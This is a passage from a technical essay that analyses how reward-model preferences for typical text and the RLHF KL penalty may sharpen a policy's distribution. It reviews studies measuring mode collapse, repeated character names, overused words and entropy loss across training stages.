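The scale of the reward also matters, because γ depends on the ratio of α to β. Multiplying all rewards by ten before training also multiplies α by ten, which raises the exponent for a 200-token response from 1.03 to 1.29 when β is 0.1. A reward model that exaggerates the preferences in its training labels would have a similar effect. Finding γ for a particular training run therefore requires measuring α on the reward model itself, in the units that training uses, rather than estimating it from human ratings.

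### When the two models differ on what is typical

The reward model may find different text typical than the reference policy does. Let q be the distribution that describes the reward model's preference, so that the reward is rtrue + α log q. The optimal policy becomes

π⋆ ∝ πref · q^(α/β) · exp(rtrue/β)

The next table applies this to the four jokes. As before, πref produces them 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the time, and α is 0.1.

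| Jokes under q (%) | Result at β = 0.1 | Result at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 / 30 / 20 / 10 | 53 / 30 / 13 / 3 | 96 / 4 / 0 / 0 |
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 40 / 30 / 20 / 10 | 40 / 30 / 20 / 10 |
| 10 / 20 / 30 / 40 | 20 / 30 / 30 / 20 | 0 / 0 / 10 / 90 |

In the last row, where the two distributions rank the jokes in opposite orders, a moderate penalty gives a more even mix than either distribution alone because the preferences partly cancel. With a weak penalty, the policy collapses onto the joke that the reference policy told least often. Mismatch therefore changes which responses the policy repeats but doesn't guarantee variety.

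Real cases probably lie between the first row and the last. If log q tends to rise by s for each unit of log πref, only the part sα of the reward model's preference adds to the penalty's pull. The rest acts like any other bias and favors responses that πref does not.

The evidence suggests that the two preferences overlap only partly. If a developer trained a Gemma policy with a Llama-based reward model, the results of Christian, Thompson and colleagues imply that πref would lean toward "Love" and the reward toward "Freedom". Even a shared base model may not guarantee a close match, since the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested did not mainly favor the styles of the models most closely related to them. But neither study measured what all the models have in common, so the reward and the KL penalty could still both favor stock phrases that are likely under every language model.

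Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimated the published α by measuring typicality with two large base models, but πref is usually a fine-tuned model and often a much smaller one. The reward a response gains per unit of log-likelihood under an actual reference policy could therefore be higher or lower than their estimate.

### Unequal lengths and curved preferences

The per-token formula for γ works only if all responses have the same length. When lengths differ, a preference for a high average and a penalty based on the total can favor different responses. In the earlier pair, one response has 100 tokens and an average log-probability of −1.0, and the other has 200 tokens and an average of −0.8. With an α of 0.57, the longer response gets 0.114 more reward, but the penalty lowers its score by 60β relative to the shorter one because its total log-probability is 60 nats lower.

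At a β of 0.01, that disadvantage is 0.6, and the reward's preference reduces it to about 0.49, so here the bias helps the response that πref makes less likely. At a β below 0.0019, the reward's preference outweighs the penalty, and the longer response becomes more likely. Whether this happens in practice depends on whether raters and reward models respond to average or total likelihood. The HelpSteer regression used only the average, so it can't show which one they respond to.

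The preference may also be curved, rising with likelihood up to a point and then falling, as human ratings of GPT-2's text did. If the reward includes some function f of ℓ = log πref, the exponent varies with ℓ:

γ(ℓ) = 1 + f′(ℓ)/β

where f′ is the slope of f. Before the peak, the slope is positive and the policy sharpens πref. Beyond it, the slope is negative, and the exponent drops below 1. If the slope is steeper than −β, the exponent is negative, and a more likely response ends up with a lower probability than a less likely one. A reward model that had learned this curve would stop the policy from collapsing onto the most predictable text. One that had learned only the rising part would not.

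Shapira and colleagues prove a more general result that needs neither a straight line nor a shared measure of typicality. They developed it for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what the user believes, but it applies to any bounded trait of a response. Let g be 1 for typical responses and 0 for all others. Then

E[g] under π⋆ − E[g] under πref = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

where the covariance is taken over responses from πref, and Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the same responses. Typical text becomes more common exactly when typical responses have a higher average exp(r/β) than the others.

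The exponential in that average gives great weight to a few very high rewards. Suppose half of all responses are typical and score 0.2. Of the unusual ones, 95 percent score 0 and 5 percent are excellent and score 1. Typical responses have the higher average reward, 0.2 against 0.05. At a β of 1, their share rises to 53 percent. At a β of 0.1, it falls below 1 percent, because the few excellent responses dominate. A reward model can therefore favor typical text on average and still lead to a policy that rarely produces it.

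When the penalty is strong enough to keep the change small, the formula simplifies to

change in typical share ≈ [Cov(g, rtrue) + α Cov(g, log πref)] / β

The first covariance is positive whenever typical responses tend to be better, for instance because they are clearer. Training would then make typical text more common even if α were zero, so a more typical policy would not by itself be evidence of double counting.

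### Stopping before the optimum

Developers rarely train until the policy reaches its optimum. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) describes an idealized procedure that has an exact formula for each step. For a single response and a fixed reward, with step size η, the formula is

πₜ₊₁ ∝ πref^(βη) · πₜ^(1−βη) · exp(ηr)

Starting from πref and using the biased reward, the exponent after t steps is

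γₜ = 1 + (α/β) · [1 − (1 − βη)^t]

The exponent begins at 1 and approaches 1 + α/β. The weight on the true reward grows in the same proportion, so stopping early gives exactly the policy that a larger β would give at its optimum. With an α of 0.1, a β of 0.05 and a step size of 1, the exponent is about 2 after 14 steps and eventually approaches 3. Stopping after 14 steps gives the four jokes probabilities of about 53, 30, 13 and 3 percent.

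Early in training, the exponent is roughly 1 + αηt, which doesn't depend on β. When β is zero, this formula is exact throughout training. A run without a KL penalty therefore still ends with a finite exponent, which depends on the run's length and step size. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes early stopping in general as an implicit form of KL regularization.

Ordinary gradient training doesn't follow this path, and it can favor typical responses on its own. In a simple policy with one adjustable number per response, the gradient for each response is proportional to its current probability, so more likely responses gain faster. Suppose two correct answers start at 40 and 10 percent and a wrong one at 50 percent, with no KL penalty and no typicality bias. By the time very small, exact gradient steps have reduced the wrong answer to 1 percent, the ratio between the correct answers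 has grown from 4 to about 30, the same change that an exponent of about 2.5 would produce.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly concludes that, without a KL penalty, the policy collapses onto the valid reasoning strategies that had the highest initial probability. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that diversity keeps falling during training without the penalty, and that adding one preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy. Someone who saw only the final policy could easily mistake this loss of diversity, which comes from the training algorithm, for the effect of a biased reward.

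A KL penalty doesn't always keep training close to the idealized path. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a problem in which the base model gives the best response a probability of at least one in six. Gradient training drives that probability almost to zero, even though the average reward rises throughout. The gradient then becomes so small that recovery can take exponentially many steps. This happens even with exact gradients and with a KL penalty of any strength, because a penalty weak enough to allow a nearly optimal policy is also too weak to prevent the early collapse. If a developer stopped training during this slow recovery, the best response would be far rarer than under either πref or the optimal policy, and the γ formula would describe the result badly.

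Huang, Jiang and colleagues recommend a strong penalty combined with regular resets of the reference policy, and prove that this avoids the collapse for a simplified class of policies. But resets also let a typicality bias accumulate. If each round reaches its optimum, k rounds are equivalent to one round with β/k, so the exponent on the original reference policy grows to 1 + kα/β. With an α of 0.1 and a β of 1, the exponent is only 1.1 after one round, but it is 3 after 20 rounds, and the four jokes then have probabilities of 64, 27, 8 and 1 percent.

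## How bland and uniform does the text become?

A sharpening exponent above 1 should make a model repeat its most likely responses. Readers who call a model's writing bland may mean this repetition, or they may mean that every chatbot gives similar answers, that the prose is full of stock phrases and plots, or that minority opinions have disappeared. A model can have some of these problems without the others.

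The problem is usually called mode collapse, a term from research on image generators that produced only a few kinds of picture. A widely discussed online post applied it to language models in 2022, after its author noticed that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 kept giving nearly the same answers. The post blamed RLHF, but its author later added a correction that OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on human-written answers and on model outputs that raters scored highly. The best-known early example therefore involved no KL penalty that a biased reward could have reinforced. A clearer case of collapse under RLHF was an OpenAI model trained too hard on a reward for positive sentiment. Whatever the prompt, its stories ended up at a wedding party, which scored well even though weddings aren't especially typical text.

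Researchers now use several measures, and each can mislead.

| Measure | What it captures | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | The share of n-word sequences that differ from one another | It falls as a text gets longer, and within a single text it can't detect repetition between texts |
| Embedding similarity | How close two responses are in a numerical representation of meaning | Responses to the same prompt score high even when their ideas differ |
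| Semantic clusters | The number of groups of responses that share an idea | The number depends on the grouping method |
| Entropy or collision probability | How evenly responses spread over a known set of answers | It ignores which answers are the common ones |

### Repetition within one model

Character names are a convenient test of uniformity, because a program can count them and a writer has thousands to choose from. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) collected 44,782 stories from 20 models in English, Spanish, French and German. Each story had to include five given objects in a fixed order. They used most of the stories to test ways to vary the names, and about 200 per model came from an ordinary prompt.

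Their main measure is the collision probability, the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories share a name. If name i occurs cᵢ times among N named characters, it is

Σᵢ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

With the ordinary prompt, the average was 7.3 percent over 19 models (the twentieth rarely named anyone). Drawing at random from about 14 equally likely names would give the same figure. Individual models ranged from 1.4 to 18.8 percent. On average, a model's most common name went to 21 percent of its named characters, and its top five names together went to 46 percent.

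In the English stories, 18.0 percent of named characters were called Elara. Jacob, the most popular name in the US birth register that the study used for comparison, accounts for 0.7 percent of births. French was the only language in which the top five names in the stories and the register overlapped. Leo led both French lists, with 16.6 percent of characters and 0.7 percent of births. The registers are an imperfect baseline because novelists don't choose names the way parents do, but that difference could hardly explain a gap this large.

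Measuring distinct n-grams did not reveal the repetition across these stories. Of their two-word sequences, 97.6 percent were distinct, and that share barely changed when other prompts removed most of the repeated names. A share that high is possible only within short texts, and a name that recurs in a hundred stories doesn't make any one of them repetitive. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) instead pooled many texts, comparing about 8 million words of model writing with the same amount of human writing. Only 16 percent of the model's two-word sequences were distinct, against 26 percent for people.

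In *SlopBench*, Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026) found the same contrast in everyday writing. They gave 18 models 112 tasks, such as emails and short essays, and sampled up to ten responses per task. In all four kinds of writing, every model had a more varied vocabulary within a text than the human texts used for comparison. Yet judging from the scores for repeated openings, a typical model began about 54 percent of its responses to a task with the same five words. For Mistral Large, the figure was 92 percent. Some of this repetition comes from emails that greet the same recipient, but ignoring greetings and headings lowered the scores only slightly. The human rate is unknown because no person wrote repeated responses to the same task.

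### Similar ideas from different models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked whether different models also give the same answers. They took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users and sampled 50 responses to each from more than 70 models, 25 of which they report in detail. They measured how similar responses were by comparing their embeddings, with 1 meaning that two embeddings point in the same direction. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity between a single model's responses to a request exceeded 0.8. Between two different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Responses to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2.

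That last comparison makes the other figures look more dramatic than they are, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and often a format. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) examined pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8, compared with 61.2 percent of same-request pairs in one of the original experiments. So the models do converge, but much less than a comparison with unrelated text suggests. The stricter baseline is also flawed because language models wrote its responses too, and a style shared by all models could make even their different ideas look similar.

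The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional plot, responses from 25 models seemed to form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models and had a language model label what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the responses and a weaver in 13.6 percent. In responses from 43 of the original study's models, the shares were 90.2 and 3.3 percent. The responses therefore had one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, rather than two main ones. Automatic clustering wouldn't have settled this, because the number of clusters depended on the algorithm. Across 12 topics, one algorithm found 22 to 41 clusters per topic, while another found 6 to 17.

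Neither study has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so many people in a large group might give that answer too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) compared fiction by language models with a human baseline in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* They took 44 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, each with two short stories by people, and had ten models write two stories per prompt. An automatic method then picked which of two stories had a narrative more similar to that of a reference story. It agreed with human annotators 82 percent of the time.

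When the reference and one candidate came from the same model, the method picked that candidate 80 to 90 percent of the time for most models. When the reference and one candidate both came from people, it picked the human candidate only 30.8 percent of the time, so a human story usually had more in common with a model's story than with another person's. Thennal D K and Hatzel suggest that models write something close to an average story. Each human story differs from the average in its own way, so it is closer to the average than to other human stories.

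The comparison is a little unfair to the models, since one person writing two stories might also repeat themselves. But stories from different models also resembled one another. When the reference story came from one model, the method picked a human's story over another model's only 9 to 17 percent of the time.

*Echoes in AI* (2025) examined 100 GPT-4 continuations of Franz Kafka's very short story *Give It Up* and found recurring plot elements. Word counts can detect a frequent word such as "bakery", but not the same turn of events described in different words.

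### Overused words that people rarely use

Language models' stories favor names like Elara over common ones like John, so training does not simply push models toward common English words. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four current models, using bare requests such as "Write a story." At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3 percent of the stories. About half mentioned a lighthouse, and 26.5 percent included the name Elias. The name occurred 2,428 times per million words, about 900 times its rate of 2.7 per million in a collection of 2,700 recent novels.

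*Antislop* (2025) reports a far larger ratio for "Elara", which Gemma 3 12B used 85,513 times as often in fiction as people do. Ratios like this are unstable because the denominator is close to zero, so a single human novel with a heroine called Elara could shrink the figure greatly.

Scientific writing shows a similar pattern. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 occurrences per million words in the base model's text to 51.4 in the tuned model's. The base figure corresponds to about one occurrence in 2.3 million words, so the exact size of the increase means little. A more reliable result is that the tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model, and 813 of them were also more frequent than in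 the real abstracts.

Juzek and Ward also asked people to choose one abstract from each of 30 pairs. The abstracts in each pair were matched for length and content but differed in how many of these words they contained. People chose the version with more of them 52.4 percent of the time. Human raters may therefore slightly prefer words that the base model rarely uses, and training could magnify that preference.

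The words that models overuse change between generations. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found that "delve" rose from 0.7 to 8.1 occurrences per million words in engineering abstracts. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) found that the word peaked in 2024 and had declined by 2026 in papers for CHI, a conference on human–computer interaction. Authors may have started to avoid it because it had become a known sign of AI writing, but the models also changed. *Beyond Via* (2026) reports that newer models have dropped "delve" and "intricate", and the typical model in *SlopBench* used "delve" no more than people do. A researcher who tracked only the best-known words would wrongly conclude that the problem had gone away.

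### Predictable for a model, rare among people

Like "photosynthesis" in an answer about plants, a word that is rare overall can be likely in the right place. Its overall frequency averages over every context c in which it could appear:

frequency(w) = Σ_c P(c) · P(w | c)

The name "Elias" is rare in English partly because few passages name a lighthouse keeper. In those that do, "Elias" may be a model's most likely choice.

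Sharpening acts on these conditional probabilities, so it can make a rare word dominant if that word is more likely than each alternative. Suppose the reference policy gives one name a probability of 3 percent and 97 other names 1 percent each, and the stories are otherwise equally likely and equally good. With a sharpening exponent of 3, the first name's share becomes 27/(27 + 97), or 22 percent. With an exponent of 5, it is 71 percent.

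Overused rare words are therefore evidence against a drift toward frequent words, but not against a drift toward text that is likely under πref. They aren't evidence for sharpening either, because a reward model could favor such words directly. Hamilton and Mimno searched the public training data of OLMo 3, a model family that includes one of the four they tested. "Elias" occurred 4.0 times per million words in web fiction and 52.7 times in the stories used after pretraining, both far below the rate in the generated stories. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories used after pretraining contained any of the 11 words. These words were more concentrated in the stories for DPO and reinforcement learning than in those for supervised fine-tuning.

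Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which were common in the other stories, and toward the harmless material that remains. Researchers could distinguish this from sharpening by checking how likely the reference policy already was to choose "Elias" when a story needs a name. If "Elias" was already the top choice, sharpening could explain its rise. If other names were more likely, something in the reward must have favored it.

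### Base models and their trained versions

In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), base models wrote more varied continuations of the same text than their instruction-tuned versions, whether variety was measured by overlap in wording, similarity in meaning or the effective number of different responses.

But base models also make more mistakes, and rambling answers increase measured diversity without giving the user more good options. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its comparison, where the base model was less competent and wrote without the chat format. Comparing only the first and last versions of a model also can't show which stage of training reduced the variety.

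Next-token entropy is a poor measure of how varied a model's ideas are. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) found that when entropy per token rose by the same amount, semantic diversity rose almost three times as much in fine-tuned models as in base models. Much of a base model's uncertainty may be about wording, so a drop in entropy after training can overstate how much variety of ideas is lost.

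By contrast, *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) concludes that alignment training doesn't increase stylistic divergence, but its results don't support that. The paper compared four base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found no statistically significant increase. Yet divergence rose in three of the four pairs, in one case from 8 to 105, and the lack of significance mostly reflects noisy measurements.

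### Lost minority views and excess variety

Surveys make it possible to compare a model's answers with those of a real population. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, define a collision ratio for this purpose:

R = (chance that two model answers match) / (chance that two people's answers match)

A ratio above 1 means the model's answers are too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means they are too varied, which Skobelev and colleagues call over-dispersion. The researchers gave four small instruction-tuned models questions from three large opinion surveys and asked each model to answer as a member of a demographic group. Three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, which means their answers were about one-third to two-thirds as varied as people's. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was closer to the human level.

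Suppose people split 60, 30 and 10 percent over three answers, and a model splits 85, 12 and 3 percent. The chance that two randomly chosen answers match is 0.46 for people and 0.74 for the model, so R is 1.6, and the least popular view has lost most of its share. A model that split 10, 30 and 60 percent would have a ratio of exactly 1 while presenting the smallest minority as the majority. A ratio of 1 therefore doesn't show that a model represents people's opinions correctly, and neither does matching entropy.

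Skobelev and colleagues also had the four models write 32 programs for each of 2,647 coding problems, then compared the programs' structure with human solutions. Median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Gemma models' programs were too uniform, while both Qwen models' programs were more varied than people's. Qwen3.5-4B's programs were therefore too varied, even though its answers to opinion surveys were too uniform. Some of the extra variety may come from errors, because the human programs had all been accepted as correct, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python.

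## How much of the loss do the two preferences explain?

No published experiment appears to answer this question directly. Researchers could do so by training policies at several values of β on reward models that differ only in their typicality weight α, then measuring how varied the policies' responses are. Lowering β should make the proportions of equally good responses more uneven if α is positive and leave them unchanged if α is zero.

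The evidence is indirect. The two preferences may contribute to the loss, but training without a learned reward model or a KL penalty can cause similar losses.

A direct test would also be hard to run without changing other factors. Suppose researchers retrain a reward model on rebalanced labels to lower α, and this also halves the spread of its scores. Halving the spread has the same effect as doubling β under the scaling rule in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), so policies would stay closer to the reference policy even if the typicality bias were as strong as before relative to the other preferences. Correcting one bias can also shift the reward onto a related feature. A reward model that no longer favors likely wording might start to favor short answers, which are more likely as whole sequences.

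Changing β alone can't separate the two preferences either, because a smaller β magnifies real differences in quality along with any typicality bias.

### Varying the KL coefficient

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts, trained it further with PPO at a β of 0.05, and sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. After RLHF, summaries of the same post varied much less in wording and meaning, though a measure based on logical contradictions barely changed. The researchers then raised β, expecting to recover some variety, but both variety and performance fell.

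This is the opposite of what a typicality bias predicts for equally good responses. But the trend can't continue indefinitely, because under a strong enough penalty the optimal policy would be the fine-tuned model, which was more varied. The reward may have favored summaries that were rare under the reference policy, so that a weaker penalty made the mix more even, or training may have ended far from the optimum.

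The reward model learned from OpenAI's human comparisons of summaries, in which Zhang, Yu and colleagues found at most a small preference for likelier text. The raters' typicality bias is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of a large loss of variety after training on these labels, although the reward model could have inherited such a bias from pretraining.

Kirk and colleagues also used the same reward model to pick the best of 16 samples from the fine-tuned model. Across different posts, the selected summaries were about as varied as ordinary samples or more varied, on the measures of wording and meaning. RLHF summaries were slightly less varied, so the reward model alone doesn't explain that drop. But picking the best of 16 can move a policy at most about 1.8 nats of KL divergence from its starting point, and PPO can move it much further.

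Most newer sweeps of the KL coefficient don't measure this loss. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the coefficient for 1-billion-parameter models on summaries and dialogue, and compared reward, KL divergence and win rates. The *AGPO* sweep measured accuracy in mathematics.

Results from different sweeps are also hard to combine, because the same β can have different effects in different implementations. Shah and colleagues found that training was stable when they added GRPO's usual estimate of the divergence to the loss, but collapsed when they added it to the reward. A researcher sweeping β in the second version could easily blame the KL penalty for a failure caused by its estimator.

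### Which training stage loses the variety?

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured diversity after each training stage of Olmo 3, an open model family. For each prompt in 15 tasks, they sampled 16 responses and measured how far apart the responses' embeddings were. The Think models learn to reason step by step before answering, while the Instruct models answer directly. Both go through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), DPO and reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

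| Models | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The reinforcement learning stage used verifiable rewards and no KL penalty, so DPO is the only stage in the table where the two preferences could combine. DPO accounts for about 6 percent of the diversity the Think models lost before reinforcement learning, and about a third of the total loss in the Instruct models. These shares are upper limits on the two preferences' direct effect, because DPO also sharpens preferences unrelated to typical text.

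The indirect effect could be larger. The fine-tuning examples came from other language models, including GPT-4 for the Instruct models, and GPT-4 was itself trained with RLHF. If double counting during RLHF made such a model's answers more uniform, models fine-tuned on those answers would learn the same uniformity, and the table would list the loss under SFT instead of RLHF.

Some of the measured loss also comes from removing mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 83 percent of the loss remained on a test of following precise instructions, 57 to 64 percent in mathematics, and less than 10 percent on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. RL-Zero kept most of its variety partly because it kept making mistakes. It solved 50 to 61 percent of grade-school math problems, compared with 93 percent for the final Think model.

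None of Karouzos and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs had a KL penalty, so their results can't show that removing the penalty helps reinforcement learning recover variety, as they suggest it does. On grade-school math, reinforcement learning without a penalty still reduced the Instruct model's diversity by an amount equal to 37 percent of the base model's.

Other models lose variety at different stages. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers to each question from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and counted how often all ten fell into a single cluster. In models based on Mistral-7B, the share of such questions rose from 0 percent for the base model to 1.5 percent after SFT and 4.0 percent after DPO. In their character-name study, Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite Liu as tracing the collapse to preference optimization and finding that SFT preserves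 diversity.

Increases of 1.5 and 2.5 points are limited evidence for such a strong conclusion. The measure also misses partial losses, because it counts a question only when no variety is left. Average next-token entropy fell from 1.175 to 1.055 nats during SFT and then to 0.776 during DPO, so SFT accounts for about 30 percent of the total decline. In a second series of models, Tulu 3, only 0.5 percent of questions had a single cluster after DPO and verifiable-reward training. Liu concludes that the severity depends on the training recipe.

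*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* likewise found that SFT and reward-based training have different effects on next-token diversity and on the diversity of whole outputs. Measuring only one kind of diversity can therefore lead researchers to attribute the loss to the wrong stage.

### Higher reward, less likely text

One result seems to contradict the idea that reward and the KL penalty both favor typical text. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* reports a correlation of −0.93 between average reward and average log-likelihood under the model as it was before RLHF. The result follows from the formula for the optimal policy. Taking logarithms gives

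log π⋆(y|x) = log πref(y|x) + r(x,y)/β − log Z(x)

In a large sample from the optimal policy, the average of the left side is close to −H(π⋆), which is a constant for a given prompt. Therefore

average log πref + (average r)/β ≈ log Z − H(π⋆)

If one large sample is more likely under πref on average than another, its average reward must be lower, whatever the reward model prefers.

The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, its reward model, and its pre-RLHF version. The researchers generated 50,000 responses to 1,000 prompts under 25 sampling settings and combined them into large resampled collections. The correlation of −0.93 is between the averages of these collections. For individual responses, the rank correlation was +0.38, so more likely responses tended to score *higher*.

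The negative correlation is therefore not evidence against double counting. Substituting the biased reward, rtrue + α log πref, into the last equation shows what double counting would change:

average rtrue ≈ constant − (α + β) · average log πref

With a β of 0.1 and an α of 0.05, each additional nat of average log-likelihood would go with 0.10 less measured reward and 0.15 less true reward. Researchers with an independent measure of quality on the same scale could in principle estimate α from the difference between the two slopes, if the policy were close to its optimum.

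The positive correlation across individual responses is closer to what double counting requires, but it doesn't measure α either. It pools responses to different prompts, and the more likely responses may simply have been better.

### Why entropy falls during training

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trace falling entropy to a covariance. To derive it, suppose a policy has one adjustable score z(y), or logit, for each response, and a response's probability is proportional to exp(z(y)). A small change Δz changes the probabilities by

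Δπ(y) ≈ π(y) · (Δz(y) − E[Δz])

The probability changes sum to zero, so the change in entropy is approximately −Σ Δπ(y) log π(y). Substituting the first expression gives

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π, Δz)

Entropy falls when training raises the logits of responses that are already likely. In an idealized update called the natural policy gradient, each logit changes by the step size η times the response's advantage A, which is its reward minus the policy's average reward. Then

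ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(log π, A)

Entropy therefore falls when likely responses also earn above-average reward. The same reasoning applies to individual tokens, where Cui and colleagues report that the covariance stays mostly positive throughout training.

A typicality bias adds directly to this covariance. Including the KL penalty, the biased objective gives

ΔH ≈ −η · [Cov(log π, rtrue) + (α + β) Cov(log π, log πref) − β Var(log π)]

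At the first step, π equals πref and the β terms cancel:

ΔH ≈ −η · [Cov(log πref, rtrue) + α Var(log πref)]

A variance is never negative, so a positive α lowers entropy at the start, whatever the value of β, unless all responses are equally likely. The penalty counteracts this only after the policy has moved.

Falling entropy isn't specific to a typicality bias, however, because the first covariance can be much larger. If four equally good jokes have probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent and α is 0.1, a first step of size 0.1 lowers their entropy by about 0.002 nats. If the same probabilities belong to four answers to a math problem, and only the most common one is correct and earns a reward of 1, a step of the same size lowers entropy about eight times as much with no typicality bias. If only the rarest answer were correct, entropy would rise.

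Tests of the covariance formula disagree. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only weak correlations between predicted and actual changes in entropy, which it attributes to the theory assuming a simpler optimizer than the one used in practice. Excluding failed training, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall between checkpoints 95.5 percent of the time in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*.

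The two results may be compatible. The link between logits and entropy holds for any small update, but the link between advantages and logits depends on the optimizer. A 95.5 percent success rate is also less impressive if entropy nearly always fell, because always predicting a fall would do well too.

Entropy can fall without a loss of useful variety. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, average token entropy was higher in wrong solutions than in correct ones for all 12 trained models shown. A model that makes fewer mistakes would therefore have lower average entropy overall, even if its correct solutions stayed just as varied.

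### The same drift without a reward model

Training with verifiable rewards is a useful comparison because it uses no learned reward model. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* covers 11 models from four families, all trained with the KL coefficient set to zero, so neither of the two preferences was present. Entropy still fell by 73 percent in the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training.

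The resulting text also became more typical. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found that the perplexity of responses under the base model kept falling during training on verifiable rewards. In an extreme case from *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025), a model trained with GRPO gave 16 identical solutions to one problem, all matching a solution to which the base model already assigned high probability. If these models had gone through RLHF, the same results would have looked like good evidence of double counting.

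One reason is that the model learns only from the responses it samples during training. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves that a correct solution is more likely to gain probability if the base model already produced it often. A solution that appears once in a thousand attempts has only about a 1.6 percent chance of appearing in a group of 16. When it doesn't appear, training reinforces only other responses.

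The paper also proves that, if training could use every correct solution, each one's probability would increase in proportion to its original value. It presents this as a second cause of collapse, but proportional increases leave the ratio between any two correct solutions unchanged, so they can't make the distribution among correct solutions less even.

Ordinary gradient updates do change that ratio, because they favor answers that are already common. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* shows that, without a KL penalty, the probabilities of outcomes i and j follow

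d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢAᵢ − pⱼAⱼ

Two correct answers with equal rewards diverge more slowly than the exponential rate described in the paper's abstract. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0, the advantage of a correct answer equals the share of wrong answers, which shrinks as training succeeds. Once one correct answer dominates, cutting the share of wrong answers a hundredfold makes the ratio of its probability to the other correct answer's only about ten times larger.

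Variety can also fall where no response earns a reward. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that the trained model gave fewer distinct answers than the base model even to questions it had never solved during training. The paper attributes this to training on the questions it did solve. A narrow range of responses to one prompt therefore doesn't show that the reward favored those responses.

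Even random rewards can reduce entropy. PPO and GRPO clip their updates, which limits how much a single update can change a token's probability. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that entropy fell when models from three families were trained on random rewards, even with equal limits on increases and decreases. In further tests with a KL penalty, the limit on increases still lowered entropy and the limit on decreases still raised it.

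A typicality bias may still have an effect in RLHF. To isolate that effect, researchers would need to compare RLHF with training that used the same optimizer, sampling and step sizes but an unbiased reward.

### Narrow data and chat templates

Fine-tuning data can also make a model's answers uniform. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the Think models' large loss of diversity during SFT to examples from only two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models started from the fine-tuned Think model and then trained on examples from more sources. On a typical task, they recovered 40 percent of the lost diversity. This suggests the choice of data matters, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because the two sets of models also had different starting points.

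SFT doesn't have to reduce variety. When Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four models on human survey answers, more data brought the variety of the models' answers closer to that of people's answers, whether the models had started too uniform or too varied. But if the training examples are uniform, a model that learns them perfectly will be uniform too.

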